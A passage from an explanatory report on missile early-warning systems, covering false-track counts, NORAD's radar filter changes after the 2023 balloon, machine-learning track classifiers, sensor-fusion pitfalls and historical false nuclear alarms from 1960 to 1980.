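The public counts conflict. According to the article that gives the 1,200-to-one ratio, Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month. If both figures described the same set of tracks, only five or six events a month would be real, or about 130 in two years. The general's "thousands" of launches is at least 15 times that. Hayes's count of six to 20 missiles on an uneventful shift is also far too high, since six a shift, at two shifts a day, is more than 350 a month.

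The reverse calculation gives an equally strange result. Two thousand launches with 1,200 false tracks each would produce 2.4 million false tracks in two years, or one every 26 seconds, which is more than any crew could work through.

The general also spoke of tens of thousands of infrared events in the same two years. Infrared events are the broader category, so they should outnumber potential missile events, but 6,500 potential missile events a month would come to 156,000 over two years.

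The most likely explanation is that the figures count different stages of the process. The 1,200 may include every track the software forms, the 6,500 may be those that people look at, and the tens of thousands may be events that crews confirmed as real sources of heat. This is an inference, and Sodders's description of the aim as reducing false events "presented to operators" counts against it. The periods also differ, since Sodders's article dates from November 2023 and the general was describing the two years to July 2025, during which Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones.

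Two other publications only weakly confirm the original numbers, because both cover the same software project. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* repeats the 1,200-to-one ratio and links the false tracks to the geosynchronous satellites of SBIRS. C4ISRNET mentions only thousands of potential incidents a month.

The stage of processing that the ratio describes makes a large practical difference. If earlier processing had already cut the ratio to 20 false tracks per launch before a crew saw them, removing 80 percent of those would leave four and raise the share of real tracks from about 5 to 20 percent. A crew could plausibly examine five tracks to find one missile, but with 241 to search, it would hardly notice that the filter had helped. The published ratio therefore strongly suggests that false tracks greatly outnumber real ones at some point in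 the chain, but it is a poor guide to how many a crew has to deal with.

Base rates also change from hour to hour. An even spread of 6,500 potential events a month is about nine an hour. If nearly all of those were false and an enemy fired 300 missiles within one hour, about 97 percent of the tracks in that hour would be real. A filter tuned for quiet periods, when almost everything it discards is harmless, would then be applied to tracks that were almost all missiles.

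### Opening the filters in February 2023

NORAD loosened the filters on its air defence radars after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed North America in early 2023. These radars differ from missile warning satellites, and the filter sorted objects by speed rather than signal strength, but the trade-off between misses and false alarms is the same. According to the Heritage Foundation (2024), the radars of the Joint Surveillance System, which the military shares with civil air traffic control, can detect targets moving at 25 to 3,000 knots. Operators can set a minimum speed, known as a velocity gate, to keep cars, birds and weather off their screens.

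Balloons drift with the wind, so a gate that removes birds may also remove balloons. The Washington Examiner's *Probing the gap* reports that General VanHerck admitted NORAD had failed to detect earlier Chinese balloons. He did not say in that article how much of the failure the gates caused, and radar range and coverage may also have contributed.

Intelligence agencies told NORAD about the 2023 balloon before its radars detected it. VanHerck testified in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Northern Command* (2023) that he learned of the balloon on 27 January, and that his radars first detected it the next day near St Matthew Island, Alaska. Advance notice helps because operators can search a small area more closely without overwhelming the whole system with false detections. In the illustrative detector, a threshold of four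 standard deviations produces 5,300 false detections a second across the full image, but only about three a second in a window of 100 by 100 pixels.

After a fighter shot down the balloon on 4 February, NORAD adjusted some of its radars' velocity gates to get a better view of smaller objects, VanHerck said at a Pentagon briefing on 12 February (transcript, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, 2023). He said the radars could also filter by altitude. By then fighters had shot down three more objects in three days, off Alaska, over Yukon and over Lake Huron (PBS, *Biden says three unidentified objects shot down likely not spy balloons*).

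The last of these shows how uncertain a track can be. On 11 February NORAD detected a radar contact about 70 miles north of the US border and sent F-15 fighters to investigate. The pilots found nothing before dark, and the radar operators lost the track. Several hours later an intermittent contact appeared farther east, and a fighter eventually shot down the object. VanHerck said a few hours after the shootdown that it was probably the same object, but he had not confirmed this.

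President Biden said on 16 February 2023 that there was no evidence of a sudden increase in objects in the sky, and that the United States was seeing more of them partly because of changes to its radars (American Presidency Project). Intelligence agencies thought the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to private companies, hobbyists or researchers (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response*, 2023). VanHerck told the Senate in March that the military never recovered the objects, so their identification remains only probable.

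The theory of thresholds predicts this sequence. A tighter filter had let surveillance balloons pass unnoticed, and a looser one revealed small, slow objects that were probably harmless. The three objects were really there, so the radars had not, strictly speaking, made a mistake. The unsolved problem was classification, because the new settings revealed objects faster than anyone could identify them.

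However, NORAD loosened the filters and put its operators on heightened alert at the same time, so the episode cannot isolate the effect of the filters. VanHerck named both changes as reasons for the extra detections. Melissa Dalton, the Pentagon official who briefed alongside him, said only that the radar changes "may at least partly explain" the increase. Neither gave the number of tracks before and after. The three shoot-downs also depended as much on the government's willingness to fire as on the behaviour of its radars. The old settings had let false tracks through too. VanHerck said that fighters had taken off in earlier years to investigate tracks that NORAD later attributed to birds or weather, or never explained.

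In the April hearing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said that opening the filters could overload analysis in real time, but that the military could not keep ignoring the data. She asked Kirkpatrick whether his office could capture it without burdening the operators. Kirkpatrick replied that the office was getting raw radar data from before the filtering stage and comparing it with pilots' reports. He hoped to find signatures and use them to build algorithms that would recognise such objects automatically. So far, people had been identifying some of the objects that fell outside the filters, which he said was too expensive to do all the time.

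## How a machine classifies sensor returns

Kirkpatrick hoped to collect signatures and build recognition algorithms from them, which is roughly how engineers make any learned classifier. In missile warning, the classifier usually comes late in the processing chain. Other software must first turn raw images into tracks, and it can do most of that with hand-written rules.

### From raw images to a track

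The software first estimates the background and subtracts it from each new image. For a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, whose view stays the same, it can estimate the background by averaging each pixel's recent readings. Subtraction largely removes the ground and slow-moving cloud but leaves a plume that has just appeared.

In low orbit, the scene below the satellite changes too quickly for simply subtracting one image from the next. GAO lists clutter as a challenge of low orbit because the satellite moves so fast relative to the Earth. A satellite 1,000 kilometres up passes over the ground at about 6.4 kilometres a second. At 10 images a second, the ground shifts by 640 metres between images, and a pixel that covered cold sea may now cover a warm beach. Software can line up the images before subtracting them, and a sensor can turn to keep pointing at one place. But the viewing angle still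 changes, so objects at different heights appear to shift relative to one another. The top of a cloud 10 kilometres high would appear to cross the ground beneath it at about 70 metres a second, even without wind, and tracking software could mistake it for a slow-moving object.

The processor on board a low-orbit satellite removes the background and then forms two-dimensional tracks. It writes each track into a standard-format message, which the satellite sends to the ground directly or through other satellites.

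Each company that builds tracking satellites also supplies a ground system to run them. The ground system passes the tracks to a shared system called SUPERNOVA, which sends every two-dimensional track to users, including military and intelligence leaders. SUPERNOVA also combines tracks from several satellites into three-dimensional tracks. According to GAO, each step has to happen in near real time.

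Users can receive a track based on a single satellite's view. Such a track gives the object's direction from the satellite but not its distance, which software needs to calculate speed or altitude. The software can estimate both by assuming that the object left the ground at a certain point and is climbing like a known missile, but that estimate already includes a guess about what the object is.

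A second satellite removes most of the guesswork. Each satellite's measurement defines a straight line from the satellite towards the object. Because of small errors the lines rarely meet exactly, so a standard method chooses the point *r* that makes this sum as small as possible:

- d₁(r)² + d₂(r)² + …

Each *d* is the distance from the point to one satellite's line. Repeating the calculation gives the object's path. The change in position gives the object's speed, and the change in speed gives its acceleration.

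Processing on board greatly reduces the data sent to the ground but also discards context. In the illustrative example, five minutes of track messages took up 0.3 megabytes, while images of the missile's immediate surroundings took up about 50 megabytes. A classifier on the ground that receives only the messages cannot check whether the bright point lay on the edge of a cloud.

### Where fixed rules end

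GAO does not mention machine learning at any of these steps. Fixed rules work well when a programmer knows in advance what to reject, such as any radar contact below a minimum speed. They are harder to write when no single measurement is enough to classify an object. A ballistic missile and a rocket carrying a satellite may pass through the same altitude at the same speed and differ only in how steeply they climb and how hard they accelerate. With dozens of measurements, a programmer would have to foresee a huge number of combinations, whereas in a trained classifier the combinations that matter are learned from data.

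One of the most useful of these measurements, which engineers call features, is brightness over time. In *Launch Operations for Direct Ascent Trajectory and Re-entry vehicles*, a 2025–26 master's thesis, López García describes how a plume's brightness changes as a rocket climbs. Low in the atmosphere, the exhaust keeps burning in the surrounding air and gives off intense infrared radiation. Higher up, the plume may dim as it mixes less effectively with oxygen, and near space it radiates only from the heat of the exhaust gases. The brightness also changes when one stage burns out and the next takes over. A forest fire or a sunlit cloud is unlikely to follow the same pattern.

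Two rockets of the same type may follow this pattern at slightly different speeds, so the method of comparison matters. *Machine learning-based classification for Single Photon Space Debris Light Curves* (2024) tested several methods of classifying objects already in orbit by their changing brightness. In one task, a method that compared brightness curves moment by moment correctly identified an average of 48 percent of each object's curves. A similar method that could first stretch or compress the curves in time identified 76 percent.

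In another task, the study's best method was about 90 percent accurate but tended to mistake Atlas Centaur rocket bodies for Russia's GLONASS navigation satellites. The other high-performing methods made the same mistake, probably because the two kinds of object produced similar signals, which a better algorithm can do little to separate.

### One track, from launch to score

López García's thesis describes a complete classifier, which is useful because the military does not publish the details of its own. The classifier sorts launches into ballistic missiles, weapons fired from the ground at satellites, and rockets carrying satellites into orbit. All the data are simulated, with about 7,000 missile trajectories, 8,500 anti-satellite trajectories and 7,000 space launches.

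The thesis uses a simple method called *k*-nearest neighbours. When a new track reaches a given altitude, the program finds the 25 stored trajectories most similar to it at that altitude. It classifies the track by the labels of these neighbours, giving closer ones more weight. Training is little more than storing the labelled examples. Many other classifiers, including neural networks, are trained by adjusting internal numbers until their outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

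López García compared trajectories by altitude because a satellite may not detect a rocket at launch, so nobody knows exactly how long it has been flying. The final version used three features: speed, acceleration and flight-path angle, which is the angle between the direction of travel and the horizontal.

The example below follows one missile through this method. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity all 25 votes count equally.

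| Altitude | Speed | Flight-path angle | Acceleration | Votes for ballistic missile | Votes for anti-satellite weapon | Votes for space launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 1.5 km/s | 50° | 35 m/s² | 18 | 4 | 3 |
| 60 km | 2.3 km/s | 40° | 38 m/s² | 12 | 3 | 10 |
| 100 km | 3.3 km/s | 34° | 45 m/s² | 13 | 8 | 4 |

At 60 kilometres the classifier is close to undecided, with 48 percent of the votes for a missile and 40 percent for a space launch. López García's program therefore keeps the results from lower altitudes and multiplies them together:

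- ballistic missile: 0.72 × 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.180
- anti-satellite weapon: 0.16 × 0.12 × 0.32 = 0.006
- space launch: 0.12 × 0.40 × 0.16 = 0.008

Dividing each result by the total of all three gives final scores of 93 percent for a ballistic missile, 4 percent for a space launch and 3 percent for an anti-satellite weapon. To avoid the rounding errors that come from multiplying many small numbers, the program adds their logarithms instead, which gives the same answer.

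### How well the thesis classifier works

López García tested the classifier on 1,000 simulated trajectories that were not among the stored examples. When the classifier used only speed and angle, its accuracy fell as the rockets approached an altitude of 100 kilometres, where the classes overlap, and recovered higher up. The most common error was to call a ballistic missile a space launch, which in a real system could lead to a missed missile launch. Adding acceleration improved the results at every altitude. When the classifier also used earlier measurements, it classified every test trajectory correctly at several altitudes, and elsewhere it confused only missiles and anti-satellite weapons.

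Those results assumed perfect measurements. A second test simulated six geosynchronous satellites, the same number as SBIRS has. They detected each rocket at an altitude of 10 kilometres, above most thick cloud, and the test added random errors of 15 to 60 microradians to the measured directions. Accuracy dropped, especially at low altitude, but according to the thesis, performance was good once the rocket had climbed high enough.

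At a distance of 36,000 kilometres, an angular error of 15 microradians shifts the measured position by about 540 metres. If the software calculated speed from two such positions a tenth of a second apart, the typical error would be more than 7 kilometres a second, faster than the example missile was flying at any point in the table. With positions ten seconds apart, the error in speed would fall to about 76 metres a second, but acceleration would still be wrong by about 13 metres per second squared, roughly a third of the values in the table. Averaging many positions would reduce these errors, but it takes time, and the crew has about three minutes. The feature that most improved the classifier is therefore one of the hardest to measure early in the flight.

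The accuracy figures are probably too optimistic for another reason. López García created many of the trajectories by rotating one simulated flight to every compass direction. A random split would put near-copies of the same flight in both the stored examples and the test cases, so the nearest neighbours would predict the class unusually well. All the intercontinental missiles were also variations on a single American type, the Minuteman III. The thesis shows that these features can separate the three classes in principle, but it is weak evidence of how often a similar program would misjudge an unfamiliar missile.

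### What a score means

A classifier's score can be read as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 93 percent of the tracks it scores at 93 percent turn out to be missiles. A highly accurate classifier may still be poorly calibrated.

Multiplying results together can make a classifier overconfident. The calculation treats every measurement as new evidence, but a missile's speed and angle barely change from one second to the next. If the program counted the uncertain result at 60 kilometres ten times in a row, the missile's score would rise from 48 to 86 percent without any new information. López García's program classified the noisy tracks once a second, so this problem could arise in practice. A class with no votes at one altitude would also drop to zero and stay there, unless the programmer set a minimum.

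The score also depends on the mix of examples in the training data. The thesis database contains as many space launches as missiles. If there were in reality four space launches for every missile, the example track's score would fall from 93 to about 83 percent. The real mix differs between a quiet month and a war, so the same measurements can justify different scores.

The thesis classifier also has no category for false tracks. If a cloud edge got through the earlier filters, the program would have to classify it as a missile, an anti-satellite weapon or a space launch. An operational system would need a "false track" class and, ideally, a way to report that a track resembles nothing in its training data.

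### Choosing the cut-off

A score becomes a decision when someone chooses a cut-off. Suppose a filter discards every track below a certain chance *p* of being a missile, and a commander regards a missed launch as 10,000 times as bad as making the crew check a false track. Discarding a track and showing it are equally costly when:

- p × 10,000 = (1 − p) × 1, so p is about 0.0001

The filter should then discard a track only if its chance of being a missile is below about 0.01 percent. But few classifiers can estimate such small chances reliably. With 25 equal votes at a single altitude, for instance, the lowest score above zero is 4 percent.

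Engineers can avoid this problem by setting the cut-off from examples. They run the classifier on labelled tracks kept out of its training and place the cut-off just below the score of the lowest-scoring real missile. Then they count the false tracks that score below it. Placing the cut-off there guarantees that the filter discards none of the real missiles in that set, so the filter needs a further test on tracks not used to set the cut-off.

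### Northrop Grumman's filter

The best-documented military classifier for infrared tracks is Northrop Grumman's False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, the software to which the figure of 80 percent fewer false tracks refers. It began as an entry in a 2022 innovation contest at Space Systems Command. Anita McCorvey, who leads the team that maintains the missile warning satellites, won $3 million of the project's $5.4 million budget in the contest, according to Sodders. Kane likened the idea to a spam filter in the command's first announcement, *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*.

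The software runs after the existing processing and leaves it unchanged. It uses dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, to classify the track as real or false in real time. Unlike López García's classifier, it was trained on real data, which the command describes as operational logs. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that the software uses "profiles", meaning proven characteristics such as speed, shape and altitude. When a country develops or modifies a weapon, the company has to add it to the training scenarios, so a new missile could fly before the software has a profile for it. Nobody has records of a real nuclear attack to train the software on.

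Accounts differ on what happens to a track that the software classifies as false. Stengel said the system would still present a doubtful track to the operator, who would decide. The command said the software would reduce the number of false events presented to operators, and McCorvey spoke of "eliminating" false tracks. If operators still had to check every suspect track, the software could help them decide which to look at first, but it would not cut the number they saw by 80 percent.

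The two descriptions could both be accurate if the software had two score cut-offs. It could remove tracks with very low scores, show those in the middle with a warning, and pass the rest on as usual. Neither the company nor the Space Force has published such a design, so it is unclear whether crews would see the tracks that the software rejects.

Both the company and the command that bought the software have an interest in its success. Their proof-of-concept study lost no real events, but how reassuring that is depends on how many of its roughly 100,000 tracks were real. If the study had one real track for every 1,200 false ones, which is the published ratio, about 83 were real. Losing none of 83 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 3.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If half of the tracks were real, the same result would rule out a loss rate above about 0.006 percent, at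 the same level of confidence. Both calculations assume that the developers fixed the cut-off before testing it on these tracks. If they chose it using the same tracks, the lack of losses would be very weak evidence.

It is also unclear whether anyone uses the software. Sodders expected the Space Force to accept it for operations by March 2025, and Reim reported that it would go into the SBIRS ground stations that year. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop Grumman appears to have announced that this happened. The Space Force has meanwhile been replacing those stations' processing software with FORGE, which may have made the project obsolete or absorbed it.

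### Machine learning closer to the sensor

FORGE may use machine learning earlier in the chain. SciTec (2025), the company that wrote its processing software, announced that the version accepted at Buckley in September 2025 had "AI/ML throughout the stack", alongside new image processing and signal detection. The company said this made the system much more sensitive, so it could detect "more and stealthier threats" sooner and follow them for longer. It gave no figures for missed launches or false tracks. Neither Space Operations Command nor Space Systems Command mentioned machine learning when announcing the delivery.

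If SciTec's description is right, learned classification is now used before tracks are formed, so it affects which faint points become tracks. A filter that works on finished tracks can only classify those that the earlier steps produce. A learned detector could find missiles that a fixed threshold would miss, though this usually also means more doubtful tracks.

Open research on faint infrared targets suggests why developers would want this. *Beyond Motion Cues and Structural Sparsity* (2025) tested a neural network on image sequences with strong added noise and an average signal-to-noise ratio of only 3.24. If that ratio is read as the number of standard deviations a target adds to a pixel, a fixed threshold of five would detect the target in about 4 percent of single images. Lowering the threshold to four would raise the detection rate to only 22 percent and produce far more false detections.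 Averaging nine images would triple the ratio, provided that the target stayed in the same pixel and the noise was random. But a moving target leaves the pixel, and the noise added in this study was structured. A network that examines several images together can use changes across the whole scene.

The study also tested its network on space debris, using synthetic images and real telescope images. Neither test involved a warning satellite viewing missiles against the Earth. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a survey of the field, credits deep learning with rapid progress in areas such as navigation, autonomous driving and environmental monitoring. It also describes continuing limits, which researchers have tried to address with larger datasets and better performance measures. Success on these public datasets makes it plausible that learned detection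 would help a warning satellite, but does not establish its error rate there.

Most open work on classifying trajectories relies on simulation too. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) generated 500 trajectories for each type of aerial target, each lasting 20 seconds, and described them with 13 features. Several of these features, such as range and the strength of the radar echo, normally come from radar, so an infrared satellite could not supply them all. The study split the trajectories into training and test sets before cutting them into one-second pieces, so pieces of the same flight could not appear in both sets, although similar simulated flights may still do so.

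The program in that study also has to predict, from motion alone, whether the target is attacking. The type of target stays the same throughout a flight, but the attack label can change from moment to moment. Such a program goes beyond classification and takes over part of the evaluation.

Manoeuvring hypersonic missiles also make classification harder. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) reviews an earlier attempt by Bartusiak and colleagues to distinguish hypersonic gliders from ordinary warheads using segments of their trajectories. It says the method is less useful when defenders need precise information early, and focuses instead on predicting the missile's path. A classifier that needs a long segment may produce an accurate result too late for the crew's first report.

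### Putting scores in front of people

Few studies have tested a classifier with the people who would use it. Ray, Conlon and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization*, built a dashboard for infrared satellite data that combined a classifier, a filter for false data and a tool for comparing a track with past ones. They trained the system on synthetic data and tested it with six US Space Force satellite operators in a simulated live scenario. The operators and the software together classified the data more accurately than the software did alone, and the dashboard was more usable than current operational systems. The result is tentative because only six operators took part, but it supports showing people the evidence along with the classifier's score.

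The Pentagon is now looking for a broader tool of this kind. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies in September for software to fuse radar, satellite imagery, video and intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts". The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. According to the request, existing tools do poorly at telling closely spaced objects apart, following new threats and updating their models of those threats.

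The software would have to handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes. The illustrative detector collects about 17,600 megabytes a minute, so outside those bursts the software would have to work mainly on data that other programs had already reduced. Track messages from a salvo of 300 missiles would total about 18 megabytes a minute.

The request allows for an analyst to decide on each alert, a person to supervise while the system acts, or the alerts to feed automated processes directly. It covers space and missile threats in general and does not specify which of these options would apply to a warning of nuclear attack.

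## How an alarm is evaluated, and what past false alarms show

On 14 March 1980 US sensors detected missiles rising from a Soviet site in the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Launches from there were not unusual, but one missile's "fan", the area where it might come down, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The next day, Odom (1980) told the president's national security adviser in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre had convened an emergency conference in response.

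Classification had apparently gone well that night, since the sensors had detected real missiles and the crews knew where they came from. The officers still had to evaluate the alarm by deciding whether the missiles, whose course was uncertain, were an attack. Early in a flight, the range of possible landing points is wide because a missile whose engines are still burning hasn't reached its final speed. For an intercontinental missile, a one percent error in that speed can move the landing point by hundreds of kilometres.

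Officers evaluate an alarm in a series of conference calls at successively higher levels. The call that night was a Threat Assessment Conference. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) places it one level below the Missile Attack Conference, which includes the president. At each level, officers consider questions a single track cannot settle, such as how many missiles are flying, whether other sensors have detected them and whether the equipment is working.

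### How evidence adds up

Software that combines evidence from several sensors can use a likelihood ratio. This is the chance of getting a report if an attack is under way, divided by the chance of getting the same report if there is no attack. Suppose a sensor reports 99 percent of real attacks and wrongly reports one in every 1,000 cases without an attack. Its report has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of two such reports:

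- odds of an attack after both reports = odds before × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

If the odds of an attack were one in 10 million beforehand, one report would raise them to about one in 10,000, and a second would raise them to about one in ten, a probability of 9 percent. All these figures are invented, but they show why a second sensor matters so much when attacks are extremely rare.

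A sensor that reports nothing also provides evidence. In the example, the sensor stays silent in 1 percent of attacks and 99.9 percent of the time when there is no attack, so silence divides the odds of an attack by about 100. This holds only if the sensor is working and could have detected the attack from where it was.

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the sensors' errors are independent. If they are, two sensors that each err once in 1,000 cases will err together once in a million. But if one in a hundred of the first sensor's errors also reaches the second, perhaps through a shared computer, they will err together about once in 100,000 cases. That is ten times as often, although each sensor is as reliable as before. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for one fault that makes several supposedly independent sources wrong at once.

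| Share of the first sensor's errors that also reach the second | How often both err together | Factor by which the second report raises the odds | Chance of a real attack after both reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (coincidence only) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 990 | 9% |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.01% |

In the bottom row, the second report adds nothing because it only repeats the first. Fusion software that treated the two reports as independent would still give the top row's answer, which would be about 900 times too high. Testing each sensor separately would never reveal the problem, and even a joint test would need hundreds of thousands of cases to distinguish the top two rows.

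### One computer for every feed

Dual phenomenology is meant to keep that share close to zero, but it protects only against sensing errors. Once both sensor feeds enter the same computer, a single faulty program or corrupted message can falsify both.

Cueing can make one sensor's report depend on another's in a less obvious way. If a satellite wrongly reports a launch, a radar may search that patch of sky with a lower detection threshold, which makes it more likely to pick up clutter. The radar's report then seems to confirm the launch, although the satellite's mistake helped cause it. Software can also count evidence twice, for instance when a radar station uses satellite data to form its track and the fusion program then factors in the satellite's report again.

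The US military is moving towards more shared processing. FORGE, the new ground software for warning satellites, should eventually take in radar data too. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has separately asked companies for a "common data fabric" to connect the Space Force's ground systems. DIU argues that keeping these systems separate forces operators to coordinate by hand and causes a critical delay. The delay is a real drawback, but separate systems are also less likely to fail together.

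Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, apply the same concern to China. They accept that fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps working if a sensor fails, but they worry that a fused verdict can hide which sensors contributed to it. An officer with only minutes to decide might then act on one confident answer without checking that two kinds of sensor had agreed. They suggest that separate algorithms for each type of sensor would be a sign that China was judging the two kinds of sensor data separately.

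Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks a dual phenomenology rule, but their evidence is thin, consisting largely of technical papers on sensor fusion and false alarms and the scarcity of published discussion of political safeguards. China keeps its launch procedures secret, so a rule could exist without appearing in any journal. Richter and Tom themselves say that the question is hard to judge with high confidence. Their evidence about China's priorities is more direct. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on artificial intelligence. The main concern in those writings was missing real attacks, which was not the main concern of US military analysts.

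### The Pentagon's request for a synthesis engine

The alert software that DIU requested in September 2026 would take fusion much further. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for software that draws on classified intelligence reports as well as sensor feeds, and keeps updating its models of how weapons perform.

Part of the request concerns classification, such as telling apart objects that fly close together. Other parts come closer to evaluation, because the software should also assign events to "specific threat actors, platforms, or patterns" and find "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts would miss. A 95 percent confidence score on such an alert could apply to very different claims, such as that an object is a missile, that a particular country launched it, or that it is part of an attack.

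Intelligence reports make the score harder to interpret. Suppose reports of a crisis lead the software to raise the odds of an attack tenfold. If the officers who receive the alert also know about the crisis, they may raise the odds tenfold again, so the same news raises them a hundredfold. They can avoid this only if they can see what went into the score. The request includes "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance", which would let an officer trace an alert to its sources, but it doesn't include separate assessments of the data from each type of sensor.

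The request's five-second limit is under 3 percent of the roughly three minutes a crew has to judge an alarm, so the computation would use little of that time. The limit does not include the time data takes to travel from the sensor or the time people need to understand the result.

DIU's request leaves the degree of human involvement open. An analyst could decide on each alert, a person could supervise, or the workflow could be fully automated. The request also calls for direct links between machines to drive automated command and control. But it never mentions nuclear warning, so it is weak evidence that the Pentagon would let software evaluate a nuclear attack. Software that companies build for missile defence could still supply the warning centres, because the same satellites serve both.

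Peck describes the planned system as open-source, but the request asks only for open standards and non-proprietary data formats, which let different products exchange data but would not let outsiders inspect the code.

### A Chinese platform and a thousand missiles

China has built a prototype with a similar purpose. Its developers claim it can monitor 1,000 missiles at once, according to The Star's *China deploys prototype of missile defence system with planet-wide coverage* (2025), a South China Morning Post report. Asia Times reports that the developers' paper claims the system can track up to 1,000 incoming missiles.

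In the passage The Star quotes from the paper, however, Li Xudong and colleagues, at a radar research institute in Nanjing, wrote that the prototype can schedule "up to 1,000 data processing tasks" across its network. A task could be any computing job, such as importing a file or updating a track. Tracking one missile might take dozens of tasks, or a single task might update the tracks of dozens of missiles. The figure therefore measures computing capacity, and the quoted passage gives no count of missiles.

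The system also sounds less like a new set of sensors in the quoted passages than in the headline. The prototype collects finished products from existing warning systems, including tracks, images, launch alerts and identification results. The researchers tested it across "multiple early warning and detection system nodes". That supports a claim about sharing data, but sharing data does not extend what the sensors can observe.

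Collecting finished products could help or hurt independence. If each radar and satellite system keeps making its own judgement, and the platform records the source of each one, commanders could still check that two kinds of sensor agree. But if one system has already used another's alert, the platform may count the same evidence twice. The quoted passages do not show which happens.

### Faults between the sensor and the screen

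The record of false alarms that reached senior officers is the best test of these concerns. In November 1979 and June 1980, US satellites and radars worked normally, and the false attack warnings came from the computers that handled their data.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for testing NORAD's computers appeared on the live warning display. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that it had all the signs of a full-scale attack on US command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the same information appeared at once at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles at the time. The three command centres seemed to agree because they were all looking at the output of one computer.

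In a memo that Odom and colleagues passed on, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how officers had exposed the error. SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, and officers there noticed inconsistencies within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and infrared satellites were working and had detected none of them. The conference concluded in under six minutes that the alarm was false. In terms of likelihood ratios, the lack of detections was overwhelming evidence against an attack, because a working satellite that might miss one missile is very unlikely to miss hundreds.

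Accounts of that conclusion differ. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. According to a later National Security Archive heading, NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles. That account is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes, and the more reassuring versions come from officials who were accountable for the system. In any case, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

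A better classifier would not have prevented this alarm, and might have made it more convincing. The scenario was meant to resemble a Soviet attack, so a program good at recognising Soviet attacks should have scored it highly. A simple rule would have caught the error by blocking the display of any track the computer could not trace to a current detection from a working sensor. Testing on a separate computer would also have prevented the alarm. NORAD had asked for one before the incident, but the request failed for lack of money.

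The failure in June 1980 was even simpler. NORAD's computers regularly sent SAC and the Pentagon messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally "000". On 3 June some of the zeros turned into twos, so the messages reported first two and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after officers had judged the warning false, and it stayed up for several hours. Commanders called off further action because the warning sensors showed nothing unusual.

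The fault returned on 6 June, but the response was smaller. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers contained the problem without convening a Threat Assessment Conference, although some SAC crews again started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip and faulty message design. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been "unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests", and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. A Senate report, however, described the second alarm as a successful reproduction of the first. GAO (1985) attributed the false warnings to a malfunctioning chip and lax test procedures.

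A classifier would have had no track to examine, but ordinary error checking could have caught the fault. The sending computer can add to each message a number calculated from the contents, and the receiving computer can repeat the calculation. If a chip changes a zero to a two on the way, the numbers will usually not match. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* attributes the deeper causes to years of poor management and the attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the warning mission.

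The best-known story about these alarms may combine events from 1979 and 1980. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning about 250 Soviet missiles and then another about 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979. But 2,200 looks like a number the faulty chip would produce, and the alarm of 3 June 1980 came in the early hours, so June 1980 seems at least as likely.

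In a memo quoted by Time, Brown told Carter that the automated parts of the system might generate "ambiguous or misleading indications" from time to time. He was much more confident that people would prevent any irreversible action. After the June alarms, the command centres set up a continuous voice link so that officers could ask one another what their sensors showed without going through the computer.

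### The moon and the clouds

Two other alarms began with something a sensor had actually detected. On 5 October 1960, a new US warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a missile attack after its beam reached the rising moon. The radar's designers had planned for objects a few thousand kilometres away, but the moon is about 384,000 kilometres away.

A simplified radar shows how the mistake could happen. If it sends 25 pulses a second, an echo from an object up to 6,000 kilometres away returns before the next pulse leaves. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and the radar sends 64 more pulses in that time. Software that matches every echo to the latest pulse will place the moon within 6,000 kilometres.

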